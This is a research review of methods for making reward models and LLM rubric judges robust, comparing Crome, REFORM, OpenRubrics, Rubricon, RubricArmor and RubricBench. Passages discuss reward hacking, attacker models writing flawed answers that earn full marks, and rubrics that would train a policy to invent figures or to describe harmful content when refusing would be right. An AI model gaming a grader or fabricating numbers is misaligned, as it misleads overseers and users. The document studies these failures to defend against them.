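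The refusal check has the weakest evidence. In each of three runs, GPT-4.1 picked out safety-critical questions from a sample of 500. If the runs are independent, the 4.1-point rise from 17.2% to 21.3% has a standard error of about 9.4 points, so the data are compatible with no increase, or with a decrease. The variation between runs is roughly what 10 to 16 safety-critical questions per run would produce. At that rate, the full dataset should contain more than 1,000 of them, enough for a far more precise comparison.

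The comparison also uses the wrong baseline for detecting what the edits did, because the oracle upgraded *rejected* answers but the baseline is the refusal rate of the *chosen* ones. If the rejected answers already refused 21% of the time, the edits did not change the refusal rate. If the edits did turn compliant answers into refusals, as Srivastava and colleagues hope, they almost certainly changed more than one trait.

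### Searching for the reward model's own mistakes

Pathmanathan and Huang avoid naming traits altogether. Their method, REFORM, is the search from the previous section in which the reward model guides a policy's choice of words. To find good answers with low scores, it considers the policy's five likeliest next tokens (words or parts of words) at each step and picks the token $v$ that minimises

$$r(x, y_{<i}v) - \alpha \log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<i})$$

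where $y_{<i}$ is the answer so far, $r$ is the reward model's score and $\pi$ is the policy's probability for the token. The second term keeps the text fluent, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. (Pathmanathan and Huang print a plus sign before $\alpha$, which would favour unlikely tokens and defeat that purpose.) To find bad answers with high scores, they train a policy on reversed preferences and search for tokens that raise the score.

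One result is a refusal to help with a cyberattack, written with erratic capitals and misspellings. The reward model scored it −1.21, compared with 2.08 for an answer explaining how to carry out the attack. A person listing traits might never think to test for this. The example also shows a weakness in the data, because the answer labelled as preferred, which scored 3.28, also describes methods of attack.

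REFORM applies the search to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently, then retrains on the original data plus the new pairs. For one safety dataset, this raised the total from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, whereas RRM used 340,296. To test the models, Pathmanathan and Huang padded the preferred answers, or capitalised, repeated or misspelled the harmful words in them. On average, REFORM's reward models lost less accuracy than the plain ones or RRM's, though they did slightly worse when words were capitalised. Accuracy on unaltered answers fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so these drops amount to about three and nine more mistakes, which could be chance.

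Retraining from scratch was important. When Pathmanathan and Huang instead trained the finished reward model further on only the new pairs, its accuracy on one dataset fell to 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

Nobody seems to have compared REFORM directly with Crome, and they have nearly opposite weaknesses. Crome's edited answers stay close to their originals, so the two answers in a pair share most features, but many of the pairs teach the reward model nothing new. REFORM concentrates on the reward model's mistakes, but its answers are new texts that can differ from their partners in every respect. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that it finds failures without finding the reasons for them. Its labels also depend on the policy producing good or bad answers when asked, and the experiments cover only harmlessness, where it is fairly easy to judge whether an answer is good or bad.

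He and colleagues combine the two approaches. They use the reward model's scores to find which behaviours it overrates, then have GPT-4o add those behaviours to rejected answers and leave the preferred answers unchanged. On a test of resistance to reward hacking, this raised an older reward model's score from 70.2% to 77.8%, while the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 74.8%. A newer model's score rose from 76.9% to 78.0% with the edited data and to 77.6% with ordinary data, so the advantage shrank from 3.0 points to 0.4.

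Accidental changes remain a problem even here. One of the behaviours is adding precise statements of uncertainty to seem more credible. In the published example, the edit was supposed to change only how credible the answer sounds, but it also added a claim of "roughly 80–90% confidence" in a forecast, which nothing in the question supports. A reward model trained on such pairs might learn to penalise invented numbers, which would be useful, or any admission of uncertainty, which many reward models already penalise too much.

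## How else can a language model be made to write good criteria?

A reward model still learns the wrong thing from a clean edit if the criterion behind it is bad. Crome's oracle names traits after reading the question and two unlabelled answers. In other methods the generator, the model that writes the criteria, may get only the question, or it may also get sample answers, a labelled pair of answers, or rubrics that people wrote for similar questions. Most of these methods send the rubric straight to a judge or verifier, but the same criteria could guide edits.

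### The question alone

The cheapest method is to show a model the question and ask what a good answer needs. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tested this with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Each model wrote a rubric, checked two answers against it and preferred the one with the higher total. JudgeBench supplied 350 pairs of answers to hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. PPE supplied 10,200 pairs that people had compared on the Chatbot Arena website. The figures are the percentage of pairs each model judged correctly:

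| What the generator had | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric, direct judgement | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| The question | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| The question and sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| The same, plus splitting, filtering and weighting | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Both models judged worse with rubrics written from the question alone than with no rubric. On JudgeBench they were right less than half the time, though even a rubric with no useful information should give about 50%. Ties probably explain this. If the criteria are so broad that both answers meet all of them, the totals are equal, and Shen and colleagues may count that as an error because they define a preference as a strictly higher total.

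Two other results fit this explanation. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) found that judges often passed both good and bad answers on broad criteria, which produced many ties. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a newer generator and found that rubrics written from the question alone were 54% to 71% accurate on the four parts of JudgeBench, counting each tie as half right.

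A generator given only the question also has to predict what could go wrong in an answer. *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the investment strategy and history of every company listed on the NASDAQ. The generated rubric required a list of all the companies, which no single answer could sensibly provide. To fix this, the paper asks the same model for criteria from five assumed viewpoints: a user, an expert in the field, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. The combined rubric instead rewarded an answer for stating that full coverage was impractical and setting a narrower scope.

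The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B scored 74.8% on JudgeBench when it used the five viewpoints, and 67.8% when it acted as a single generic evaluator that also had a sample answer. Assuming a role can help a model include knowledge it would otherwise have left out, but can't supply expertise it lacks.

### Adding sample answers

Sample answers show the generator where real answers differ. In the test above, adding them raised GPT-4o's score on JudgeBench from 42.9% to 66.8%, but in the other three columns, rubrics written with them still did slightly worse than no rubric.

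The results also depend heavily on which model wrote the samples. Shen and colleagues' full method scored 73.3% on JudgeBench with samples from both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 72.4% with Gemini's alone, and 62.3% with GPT-4o's alone. They suggest that GPT-4o benefits from seeing another model's style of reasoning.

Some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct answers may well have reached the judge through the rubric, which would explain the gain more simply. JudgeBench questions have right answers, and Gemini, the stronger model, presumably finds more of them. The generator's instructions forbid criteria that answer the question, but they also ask for self-contained criteria and give "Canada's capital is Ottawa" as the content of a good one. One could test this explanation by showing Gemini's answers to a judge that has no rubric and measuring how much of the gain remains.

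The main risk with samples is that the generator treats their incidental features as requirements. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) had a model compare answers with an expert's and turn each flaw into a criterion. The new criteria tended to demand the expert's particular choices, even where other choices were just as good.

### Adding the label

A label tells the generator which answer somebody preferred. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu and colleagues use it as follows:

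1. GPT-4.1 mini reads the question and extracts its explicit demands, such as a word limit. These become "hard rules".
2. It compares the chosen answer with the rejected one and lists the concrete reasons why the chosen one is superior.
3. It turns each reason into a general principle. The prompt rules out any criterion that mentions a specific fact, name or event.
4. A judge model reads the rubric and the two answers and picks a winner. The rubric survives only if the pick matches the known label.

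Liu and colleagues then train two small models on the surviving rubrics. One writes a rubric from the question alone, so new questions need no labelled pair, and the other judges answers with that rubric. In one test, a user asked for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Two existing reward models picked an answer that broke the limit. The trained judge checked the limit first and picked the answer that kept to it.

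The trained pair of 8-billion-parameter models averaged 70.1% accuracy across ten sets of comparisons, compared with 57.7% for the same base model without the training and 61.7% for the best existing reward model of similar size. Much of the benefit seems to come from the hard rules. When a commercial judge used generated rubrics, its accuracy rose from 13.2% to 42.5% on precise instruction following but fell from 89.6% to 79.6% on ordinary chat.

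The weak point is the second step. Like Crome's oracle, a generator that is told which answer won can produce a respectable but false reason for the choice, and the filter won't remove it. If an annotator picked an answer for its length, a rubric that rewards "exploring the subject in depth" will probably reproduce the label.

If the label is wrong, the filter rejects a good rubric for favouring the other answer and keeps one that supports the wrong answer. A rubric that does nothing can also pass, because the judge may guess the label without it. The commercial judge averaged 64.9% on the ten test sets with no rubric. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may carry biases from the underlying data and models.

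The ban on specifics stops the generator from copying details out of the chosen answer, but it also excludes criteria like "gives the year as 1912", so the judge has to know the year itself. This may partly explain why the trained generator did poorly in tests by Yang and colleagues, where a verifier checked criteria one at a time. Its rubrics averaged 68.0%, while those from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was simply asked for a rubric, averaged 70.1%. Gemini is also a newer model, so the comparison doesn't test the method alone.

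*CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to ground rubrics in evidence from the text. A large model first profiles each answer on the dimensions that matter for the question, quoting the relevant words from the question and the answer. A second step condenses the differences between the two profiles into a short rubric, and a filter again keeps the rubrics that reproduce the label. A generator trained on only 3,000 examples then wrote rubrics for an 8-billion-parameter judge that had no further training. The judge averaged 85.8% on three benchmarks, compared with 83.5% for a 32-billion-parameter rubric-based model.

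Quotations make it harder for the generator to invent a difference between two answers, but it can still pick a real difference that didn't affect the choice.

### Borrowing rubrics that people wrote

Dhole and Agichtein give the generator human rubrics for similar questions. Their system represents the new question's meaning numerically, finds the most similar questions in a collection with human rubrics, and puts those questions and their rubrics in the prompt. For health questions, it uses 20 examples. The generator can learn from them how detailed experts like to be and what they tend to penalise. A rubric for one question about chest pain probably also lists warning signs that matter for another.

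The method needs a collection of human rubrics that covers the subject, so it can't be used for many of the questions where an oracle would be most useful. It can also import criteria that don't apply, for example when two questions about the same drug look alike but only one comes from a pregnant patient. Tkachenko and colleagues added expert rubrics from the same dataset to their own generator's prompt and saw no improvement. They suggest that the questions differed too much, or that their long instructions already covered what the examples could add.

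### Splitting broad criteria

Recursive Rubric Decomposition, the full method in the table above, starts from the observation that a criterion is too coarse to show where the sampled answers differ if most of them meet it.

The generator reads the question and eight sample answers and proposes a first rubric, with 7.4 criteria on average. A judge checks every answer against every criterion. Whenever more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, the generator must propose two narrower criteria. In an example about malicious prosecution, the first rubric had a criterion for whether the answer considered the legal elements of the claim, and the final rubric names all four elements.

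New criteria then go through filters. One removes a criterion if it favours the answers of a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over those of GPT-4o. Shen and colleagues admit that this filter can go wrong on questions where people prefer caution, brevity or a refusal, and recommend turning it off for those. Other filters remove criteria that contradict or largely repeat an existing one. The loop stops after 15 rejections, by which time the average rubric has about 20 criteria.

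The method had the best accuracy in all four columns of the table. Shen and colleagues also used its rubrics as rewards for training a small model, Qwen3-4B. This raised the model's score on BiGGen Bench, a test of open-ended tasks, from 77.9% to 82.8%. The score was 79.2% when the rubrics came from a single prompt with sample answers.

### How overlapping criteria count one quality twice

Splitting tends to produce criteria that overlap. Suppose a rubric for a question about a medicine has three criteria of equal weight: "states the maximum daily dose", "says how much is too much" and "warns about alcohol". The first two are nearly the same, so the rubric unintentionally counts the dose twice. An answer that covers only the dose scores 2/3, while one that covers only alcohol scores 1/3.

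Overlap also limits what a longer rubric can achieve. Shen and colleagues derive an upper bound on the chance that the total picks the wrong answer. In the simplest case, where $m$ criteria are equally informative and every two of them have errors with correlation $\rho$, the bound shrinks exponentially with

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

which works like a count of independent criteria. With no correlation, going from 7 criteria to 20 raises it from 7 to 20. With a correlation of 0.5, it goes from 1.75 to 1.90, so the 13 extra criteria add almost nothing.

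To correct for overlap, they set the weights from the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the criteria's scores vary together across answers:

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. In the medicine example, let the two dose criteria have a correlation of 0.8, let the alcohol criterion be independent, and give all three a variance of 1. The dose criteria then get weights of 0.75 each and the alcohol criterion gets 1. The answer about the dose now scores 0.60 and the one about alcohol 0.40.

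That is fairer than 0.67 against 0.33, but it still favours the dose. Even as the correlation approaches 1, the scores only reach 0.59 and 0.41. Giving the two dose criteria half the weight each would make the scores equal. The formula can also lower the weight of criteria that don't overlap in meaning. For example, the dose and alcohol criteria will be correlated if careful answers tend to mention both.

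In practice, the weights matter less than the criteria. On JudgeBench with GPT-4o, equal weights gave 70.0% accuracy and corrected weights gave 73.3%. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) held the criteria and the individual verdicts fixed and changed only how the scores were combined. Adding the correction lowered accuracy by 1.0 point with one judge and raised it by 0.3 points with another.

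Fu and colleagues take the opposite view of overlap. They delete a criterion only if its wording exactly matches another's, because agreement between several roles may show that a point is important. Agreement between five people would be good evidence of that, but one model plays all five roles, so a repeated criterion may just be something the model always brings up. In the NASDAQ rubric, two criteria reward an answer for admitting that the request is impractical, and together they carry 6 of the 25 points.

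### Selecting, adding and pruning

Rubricon, from October 2026, borrows the comparison between a strong and a weak model and uses it more widely. Tkachenko and colleagues collect five answers from GPT-5.1 and three from Llama 3.1 8B. A verifier checks each answer against each criterion three times. The edge of a criterion $c$ is

$$e(c) = p_{\text{strong}}(c) - p_{\text{weak}}(c)$$

where $p$ is the share of checks that the model's answers pass. If the strong model's answers pass 12 of 15 checks and the weak model's pass 3 of 9, the edge is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47.

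The generator drafts five rubrics from the question and the strong model's answers, and Rubricon selects the draft with the highest average edge. It then adds criteria in four steps. First, it takes useful criteria from the other four drafts. Second, it checks that every explicit request in the question has a criterion. Third, the model writes deliberately bad answers that the rubric might miss, and a reviewer that hasn't seen the rubric looks for their defects. Fourth, the model writes an answer meant to satisfy the whole rubric, and a reviewer lists what that answer still lacks. The defects and omissions found in the last two steps become new criteria.

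Pruning removes any criterion with an edge below −0.10, and any that a language model flags as easy to satisfy with a weak or evasive answer. The adding and pruning steps then run a second time.

Selection, which relies entirely on the edge, accounted for only about a tenth of the first round's improvement in agreement with expert rubrics. About two thirds came from writing new answers and looking for faults in them, and most of the rest came from pruning.

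Tkachenko and colleagues compared Rubricon with an older method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, as a source of rewards for training Qwen3.5-9B on health questions. On 500 new questions, the model trained with Rubricon scored 0.739 on physicians' criteria, and the model trained with the older method scored 0.708. The Rubricon model also scored higher when two other verifiers graded the same answers. On a set of difficult human preferences, Rubricon matched people's choices 59.8% of the time and the older method matched them 58.7% of the time. That difference is well within the margin of error, and the test left out about half of the comparisons because the scores were too close.

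### Does a good criterion have to separate answers?

OpenRubrics, Recursive Rubric Decomposition and Rubricon all assume that a useful criterion is one that some answers meet and others don't. A criterion that every answer meets adds the same amount to every score, so it can't change a ranking. It usually can't affect training either, because common training methods compare each answer's score with the average for the same question. Tkachenko and colleagues conclude that a rubric should leave out basic criteria that any existing model would pass.

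But a criterion can separate the two models' answers for reasons other than quality. GPT-5.1 and Llama 3.1 8B differ in accuracy, and presumably also in length, layout and tone. Suppose all five of the strong model's answers run past 300 words and only one of the weak model's three does. "Discusses the topic at length" then has an edge of 0.67. If the strong model always gives the correct dose and the weak model does so two times out of three, "Gives the correct dose" has an edge of only 0.33, so choosing criteria by edge favours length over correctness. Preference pairs have always had this problem, although here the preferred answer is the one from the stronger model instead of the one an annotator chose.

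Qian and colleagues tested selecting criteria only by how they behave when judges apply them. From a pool of possible revisions to a rubric, they chose the criteria that best separated six sample answers and on which different judges agreed most. Of the criteria chosen this way, 17.84% were invalid for the task. When they removed invalid candidates before choosing by behaviour, they kept about half of the gain in separation. The combined method was only slightly more accurate, averaging 49.9% on 750 difficult pairs, against 48.1% for rubrics written with neither step. They measured separation as the variance of a criterion's scores across two answers, so a criterion that favours the worse answer can count as highly discriminating.

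When all the samples are good, a method whose criteria must separate them has to reward something else. Shen and colleagues give the example of a trick question: there are 10 apples today, and somebody ate 1 yesterday, so how many are left? The first rubric covers the answer, 10, and the reasoning behind it. Further rounds add two criteria that reward imaginative storytelling about the apples.

In another of their examples, a user wants the shortest possible email selling a website-speed service to online shops, with a focus on revenue. The first rubric has seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words and a warning against technical jargon. The final rubric has 30 criteria but no word limit, and only one criterion requires concise language. Others require an analogy, case studies, a step-by-step account of the service and the names of technologies such as caching. An email that met them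 all would be long. One criterion requires specific dollar amounts, which the user never supplied, so a model trained on this rubric would learn to make them up.

An outside test suggests that these examples are not due to chance. Yang and colleagues compared the equal-weight version of Recursive Rubric Decomposition with rubrics written from the question alone. Decomposition raised accuracy on all four parts of JudgeBench, including by 14 points on reasoning. However, it lowered accuracy on chat from 64.4% to 60.0% and on safety from 89.9% to 80.9%. Splitting criteria seems to help most when answers can be right or wrong, and to hurt when most answers already meet the important criteria.

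The same tension appears in Rubricon's pruning of criteria for a medical emergency. A user writes that a friend has eaten peanuts, has a swollen throat and is struggling to breathe. The criteria that Rubricon removed as shallow included one against reassuring the user that the friend can stay at home, and one against advice that adds to the danger, such as encouraging the friend to walk or run. Tkachenko and colleagues note that every sample answer met three of the removed criteria, and they think future answers are unlikely to contain the flaws those criteria guard against. Pruning was the right choice for ranking the test answers, because the shorter rubric's ranking was much closer to that of the physicians' rubric. The shorter rubric still required the answer to tell the user to call an ambulance.

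It makes sense to prune criteria that every answer meets when the goal is to compare finished models, but to keep them during training, because the policy changes. A criterion that has no effect today will still penalise the first answer that stops meeting it. Keeping it requires an extra check per answer and adds a little noise from the verifier's mistakes, which seems acceptable for a criterion about not endangering someone.

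### Looking for bad answers that earn full marks

Yang and colleagues' RubricArmor tests whether a bad answer can satisfy the whole rubric, rather than whether each criterion separates the samples. An attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but contains a serious defect. A verifier confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms that the defect is real and makes the answer substantially worse. A repair model then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

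In the simplest example, the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the rubric checks only for "Paris". An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks, so the fix is to add a criterion about the location. Under this test, an essential criterion is worth keeping even if every sample meets it, because a bad answer would pass without it.

RubricArmor averaged 77.1% on nine sets of comparisons, against 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics written from the question alone. Its average fell to 71.7% when the model looked for weaknesses without writing actual answers, and to 72.8% when it wrote answers without trying to exploit the rubric.

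The France example also shows a possible limit of the approach. An answer could add any number of false statements about Paris, and a rubric can't have a criterion for each. A general criterion against factual errors would cover them all, but only if the verifier can identify the errors. The same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, also attacks, judges the defects, repairs and reviews. If it has a fact wrong, it will miss the same mistake in an answer, and the rubric will keep giving that answer full marks.

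## How close do the oracle's criteria come to those people write?

A generated rubric can look sensible and still leave out what matters most. Comparing it with a rubric that people wrote for the same question can reveal such gaps. In a test on deliberately difficult pairs of answers, language models picked the better answer 47% to 60% of the time using rubrics they wrote themselves, and 73% to 85% of the time using rubrics written by people. In a training experiment, however, generated rubrics worked about as well as physicians' rubrics.

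### How people write rubrics

The best-known human rubrics are those of HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. An answer earns the points of every criterion it meets, and its score is that total divided by the sum of all the positive points available for the conversation. A criterion with negative points therefore has to describe something a good answer would not do.

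In one conversation, a woman in labour at a small rural health post with no surgical unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' rubric has 14 criteria. An answer earns 10 points for telling her that the staff will arrange an urgent transfer, and 7 for explaining that if the umbilical cord comes out first, she should raise her hips and not push the cord back in. It loses 10 for suggesting manoeuvres that she can't perform on herself.

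ClinConsensus is a Chinese medical test with 2,500 cases and exactly 30 yes-or-no criteria for each. In a pilot, the physicians found that most cases needed 28 to 32 criteria. A second physician reviewed every case.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has rubrics for a wider range of requests, including chat, coding, science and safety. Two annotators independently wrote criteria from the instruction, without seeing any answers. They had to include requirements the user left unstated, such as rest breaks and accessible routes on a walking tour for elderly visitors. A senior reviewer then merged their lists, keeping only the criteria that both supported and cutting anything subjective or inessential. Most of the rubrics have four to six yes-or-no items.

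### The same judges with two kinds of rubric

RubricBench, released in March 2026, has 1,147 pairs of answers from existing preference datasets, each labelled with the answer people preferred. Zhang and colleagues kept a pair only if it was difficult in at least one of three ways: the instruction made several demands, some of them unstated; the worse answer looked better, for instance because it was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident; or the reasoning contained at least two distinct errors that a correct-looking conclusion might hide.

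Each judge compared the answers with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the instruction, and with the human rubric. The figures are the percentage of pairs it judged correctly:

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
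| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 19 points higher when it wrote its own rubric, but Gemini 3 Flash gained less than two. Human rubrics added another 22 to 28 points for every judge. Stronger judges gained about as much from them as weaker ones did, so better reasoning alone doesn't seem to produce better criteria.

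More computation didn't help either. When GPT-4o mini sampled 32 rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, while Gemini 3 Flash stayed at around 57%. Rounds of revision changed each model's accuracy by about a point at most. But Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two criteria drawn at random from the human rubric, and 85.3% with up to eight.

Zhang and colleagues also gave both kinds of rubric to two people, who judged 100 of the pairs. They were right 92% of the time with the human rubrics and 61% with rubrics from Gemini. Gemini scored 83% and 54% on the same pairs. This is good evidence that the generated rubrics are at fault, because capable human judges did badly with them too. It would have been useful to test people with no rubric. If they had scored 85%, the generated rubrics would have been making their judgements worse.

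### A savings question with no interest rate

One instruction in RubricBench reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The user doesn't give an interest rate. One answer asks for the rate without calculating anything, while the other assumes 3% and works out a figure.

Under the human rubric, the answer should point out that key facts such as the interest rate are missing, avoid a specific calculation based on guesses, and ask the user for the missing facts. The first answer meets all three criteria. The generated rubric instead checks whether the arithmetic is right given the assumptions. The first answer has no arithmetic, so it fails, and the answer with the invented rate wins.

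The guess matters a great deal. If the user has 120,000 to deposit and the bank adds interest once a year, the balance after 30 years is

$$120{,}000 \times 1.03^{30} \approx 291{,}000$$

at 3%, but about 519,000 at 5%. The user might also mean 120,000 a year, or a loan. An answer can get every step of the calculation right and still be off by hundreds of thousands.

The generated rubric seems to come from treating the instruction as a task to complete and listing the features of a completed task. Another pair in RubricBench follows the same pattern. The user wants Java code that converts every possible SQL query into the query language of the MongoDB database. Converting every query isn't realistic, and the human rubric requires the answer to admit this and define a workable subset. The generated rubric requires specific libraries that the user never mentioned, and penalises the honest answer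 for being incomplete.

The human rubric for the savings question is open to criticism too. Many users would prefer an answer that explained the problem, gave figures for several interest rates and asked which one applied. That answer would probably fail the criterion against calculating from guesses. The rubric gives the right verdict on these two answers, but a policy trained on it could learn to ask questions when a rough estimate would be more useful.

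### How many of the human criteria do models find?

To compare the lists directly, Zhang and colleagues had a language model check each generated criterion against the human ones. Two criteria match only if they would accept and reject essentially the same answers. Recall is the share of human criteria with at least one match:

| Method | Criteria per rubric | Human criteria found (recall) | Generated criteria with no match |
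|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| OpenRubrics | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |

The OpenRubrics entry uses a prompt in the style of that method, not its trained generator. The best method misses nearly half of what people considered essential, even though it starts from broad criteria that people selected.

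The recall figures are worrying. The last column, which Zhang and colleagues call the hallucination rate, is the share of a model's criteria that match none of the human ones. Those criteria are not necessarily made up, and much of the rate follows from the length of the lists. If people write five criteria and a model writes 15, the model could include all five and still have 10 unmatched, or 67%. A criterion can also fail to match because it is slightly broader than the human one.

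Their data suggest that most unmatched criteria are reasonable. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how necessary each criterion was, from 1 (irrelevant or invented) to 5 (essential). It gave the lowest rating to 17.9% of the generated criteria, but also to 10.1% of the human ones. The average rating was 3.68 for the generated criteria and 3.83 for the human ones. A model's ratings may be biased towards a model's criteria, but the difference between 18% and the 54% to 76% in the table is too large to dismiss.

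Similarity to the human list is also a poor predictor of accuracy. CheckEval's rubrics included more of the human criteria than OpenRubrics' did, but with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge they led to the right verdict less often (53.8% of the time, compared with 57.8%). A long list can include the decisive criterion and still lead to the wrong verdict if a dozen minor ones together outweigh it.

The comparison also lacks a human baseline. Two annotators separately wrote a rubric for every instruction, so Zhang and colleagues could have reported how many of one annotator's criteria also appeared in the other's rubric. A recall of 54% is close to human performance if people find only 60% of each other's criteria, but poor if they find 90%.

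### Mistakes that good rubrics don't prevent

Even with human-written rubrics, the best judge gets about 15% of the pairs wrong, and Zhang and colleagues describe several ways this happens. In one case, the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that one answer lacked it but still chose that answer for its better explanation, treating the requirement as one consideration among several.

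In another case, the user wanted a screenplay about a real professional quarterback, and neither answer named one. The judge counted the remaining criteria and picked the answer that met four out of five. Counting treats every criterion as equally important, which the people who wrote the rubric may not have intended.

A person's rubric, like a generated one, can omit the one thing that distinguishes two answers. In one case, two answers about drinking enough water met every criterion a person had written, so the judge made up another criterion to break the tie.

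### How much of the gap comes from choosing hard pairs?

With no rubric, DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 38.8% of the time, which is worse than chance. A competent judge does this badly only when the pairs were selected to mislead it. Zhang and colleagues chose pairs with features known to mislead models, and used judge models in part of the selection, but didn't look for pairs that mislead people. This lowers the scores of models working alone more than those of models with human help, so the 22-to-28-point gap is probably larger than it would be on ordinary questions.

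The human rubrics had another small advantage. Annotators wrote them without seeing the answers, but the quality checks included testing rubrics on other model answers to make sure they separated good answers from bad ones. The generated rubrics in the main comparison were not tested this way. As the previous section described, models write much better criteria when they are given sample answers than when they are given only the question.

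Sample answers don't close the gap, however. Rubricon uses them, and it agreed with people only 59.8% of the time on RubricBench, a set of difficult preferences. In the same test, Tkachenko and colleagues let a coding agent build its rubrics however it liked, and it agreed with people 59.3% of the time. Both figures leave out near-ties, and leaving them out should have made the task easier.

The gap on these pairs is real, though larger than the typical one. Criteria also matter most on hard pairs, because a reward model can pick a good long answer over a bad short one without a rubric.

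### Why was safety the worst category?

On RubricBench's safety pairs, judges were right 25% to 39% of the time with generated rubrics and 89% to 95% of the time with human rubrics. In one example, the user asks for a detailed description of a real pop star's headless body. The human rubric requires a brief, respectful refusal. The generated rubric has criteria for how fully the answer describes the neck and feet, so the refusal loses.

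Crome's largest gain on RewardBench was also in safety, which is odd if oracles are so bad at writing safety criteria.

One possible explanation is that Crome's oracle has access to the answers. If the winning answer refused a harmful request, the oracle has a strong hint that refusing was right. RubricBench gave its generators only the instruction, and an instruction to describe something can lead them to write criteria for a good description.

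Crome may also have used a separate, unpublished prompt for safety questions. That prompt might simply have told the oracle to treat refusals as good answers to harmful requests.

RubricBench and Crome also use their criteria differently. A judge in RubricBench has to follow the rubric, so omitting refusal from it nearly determines the verdict. A missing criterion does less damage in Crome, where the criteria only shape some of the training data.

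But the choice of pairs probably explains more than any of these. In tests by Yang and colleagues, rubrics that a Gemini model wrote, also from the question alone, scored 89.9% on safety. On RubricBench, a closely related Gemini model scored below 30%. DeepSeek-V3.2 did about as badly on the safety pairs with no rubric (33.8%) as with a rubric in the style of OpenRubrics (31.3%), so the rubrics didn't cause the failure, although they didn't prevent it.

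Only 7% of RubricBench, or about 80 pairs, concerns safety, so each figure could easily be off by ten points. That isn't enough to explain a difference of 50 points or more between human and generated rubrics. Models seem to write adequate criteria for plainly harmful requests but miss the need to refuse when the request looks like an ordinary writing task. Testing a Crome reward model on these 80 pairs would show whether its safety gain extends to such cases.

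### Do generated rubrics rank answers as experts' rubrics do?

Two rubrics can have few criteria in common and still agree about which answers are best. For training, that agreement matters more than similar wording. Tkachenko and colleagues measured it by having eight other models answer each question and ranking the answers with both the expert rubric and the generated one. Spearman's rank correlation compares the two rankings:

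$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers and $d_i$ is how many places answer $i$ moves between the rankings. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones give about 0, and reversed ones give −1.

| Benchmark | Subject | Best other method | Rubricon | Criteria per expert rubric | Criteria per Rubricon rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProfBench | Finance, consulting, physics | 0.394 | 0.424 | 30.5 | 41.9 |
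| ACE | Shopping, DIY, gaming, food | 0.333 | 0.385 | 7.4 | 25.0 |
| PRBench | Finance, law | 0.497 | 0.516 | 16.6 | 38.8 |
| HealthBench | Health | 0.365 | 0.388 | 14.7 | 23.4 |

Rubricon did best on all four, and also on RubricBench, though narrowly. The average correlation is only moderate, at 0.43. With eight answers, this means an answer typically sits about 2.4 places from where the expert rubric puts it, compared with 3.2 if the order were random. A policy trained on these rubrics would get some useful guidance from each question, along with a lot of noise.

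The true agreement may be somewhat higher than this. Most of the eight models are strong, so many of their answers are probably close in quality, and small errors by the verifier can change the order. Two experts' rubrics for the same question wouldn't give identical rankings either. On the other hand, the generator had expert material to work from on two of the benchmarks, with step-by-step reasoning on PRBench and an example answer on HealthBench.

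Extra computation did help on this measure. Pooling the criteria from five drafts raised the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.40, but produced rubrics with more than 100 criteria. Rubricon's rounds of adding and pruning reached 0.43 with about 32 criteria. RubricBench's finding that more samples don't help may therefore apply only to simple sampling and revision on its own hard pairs.

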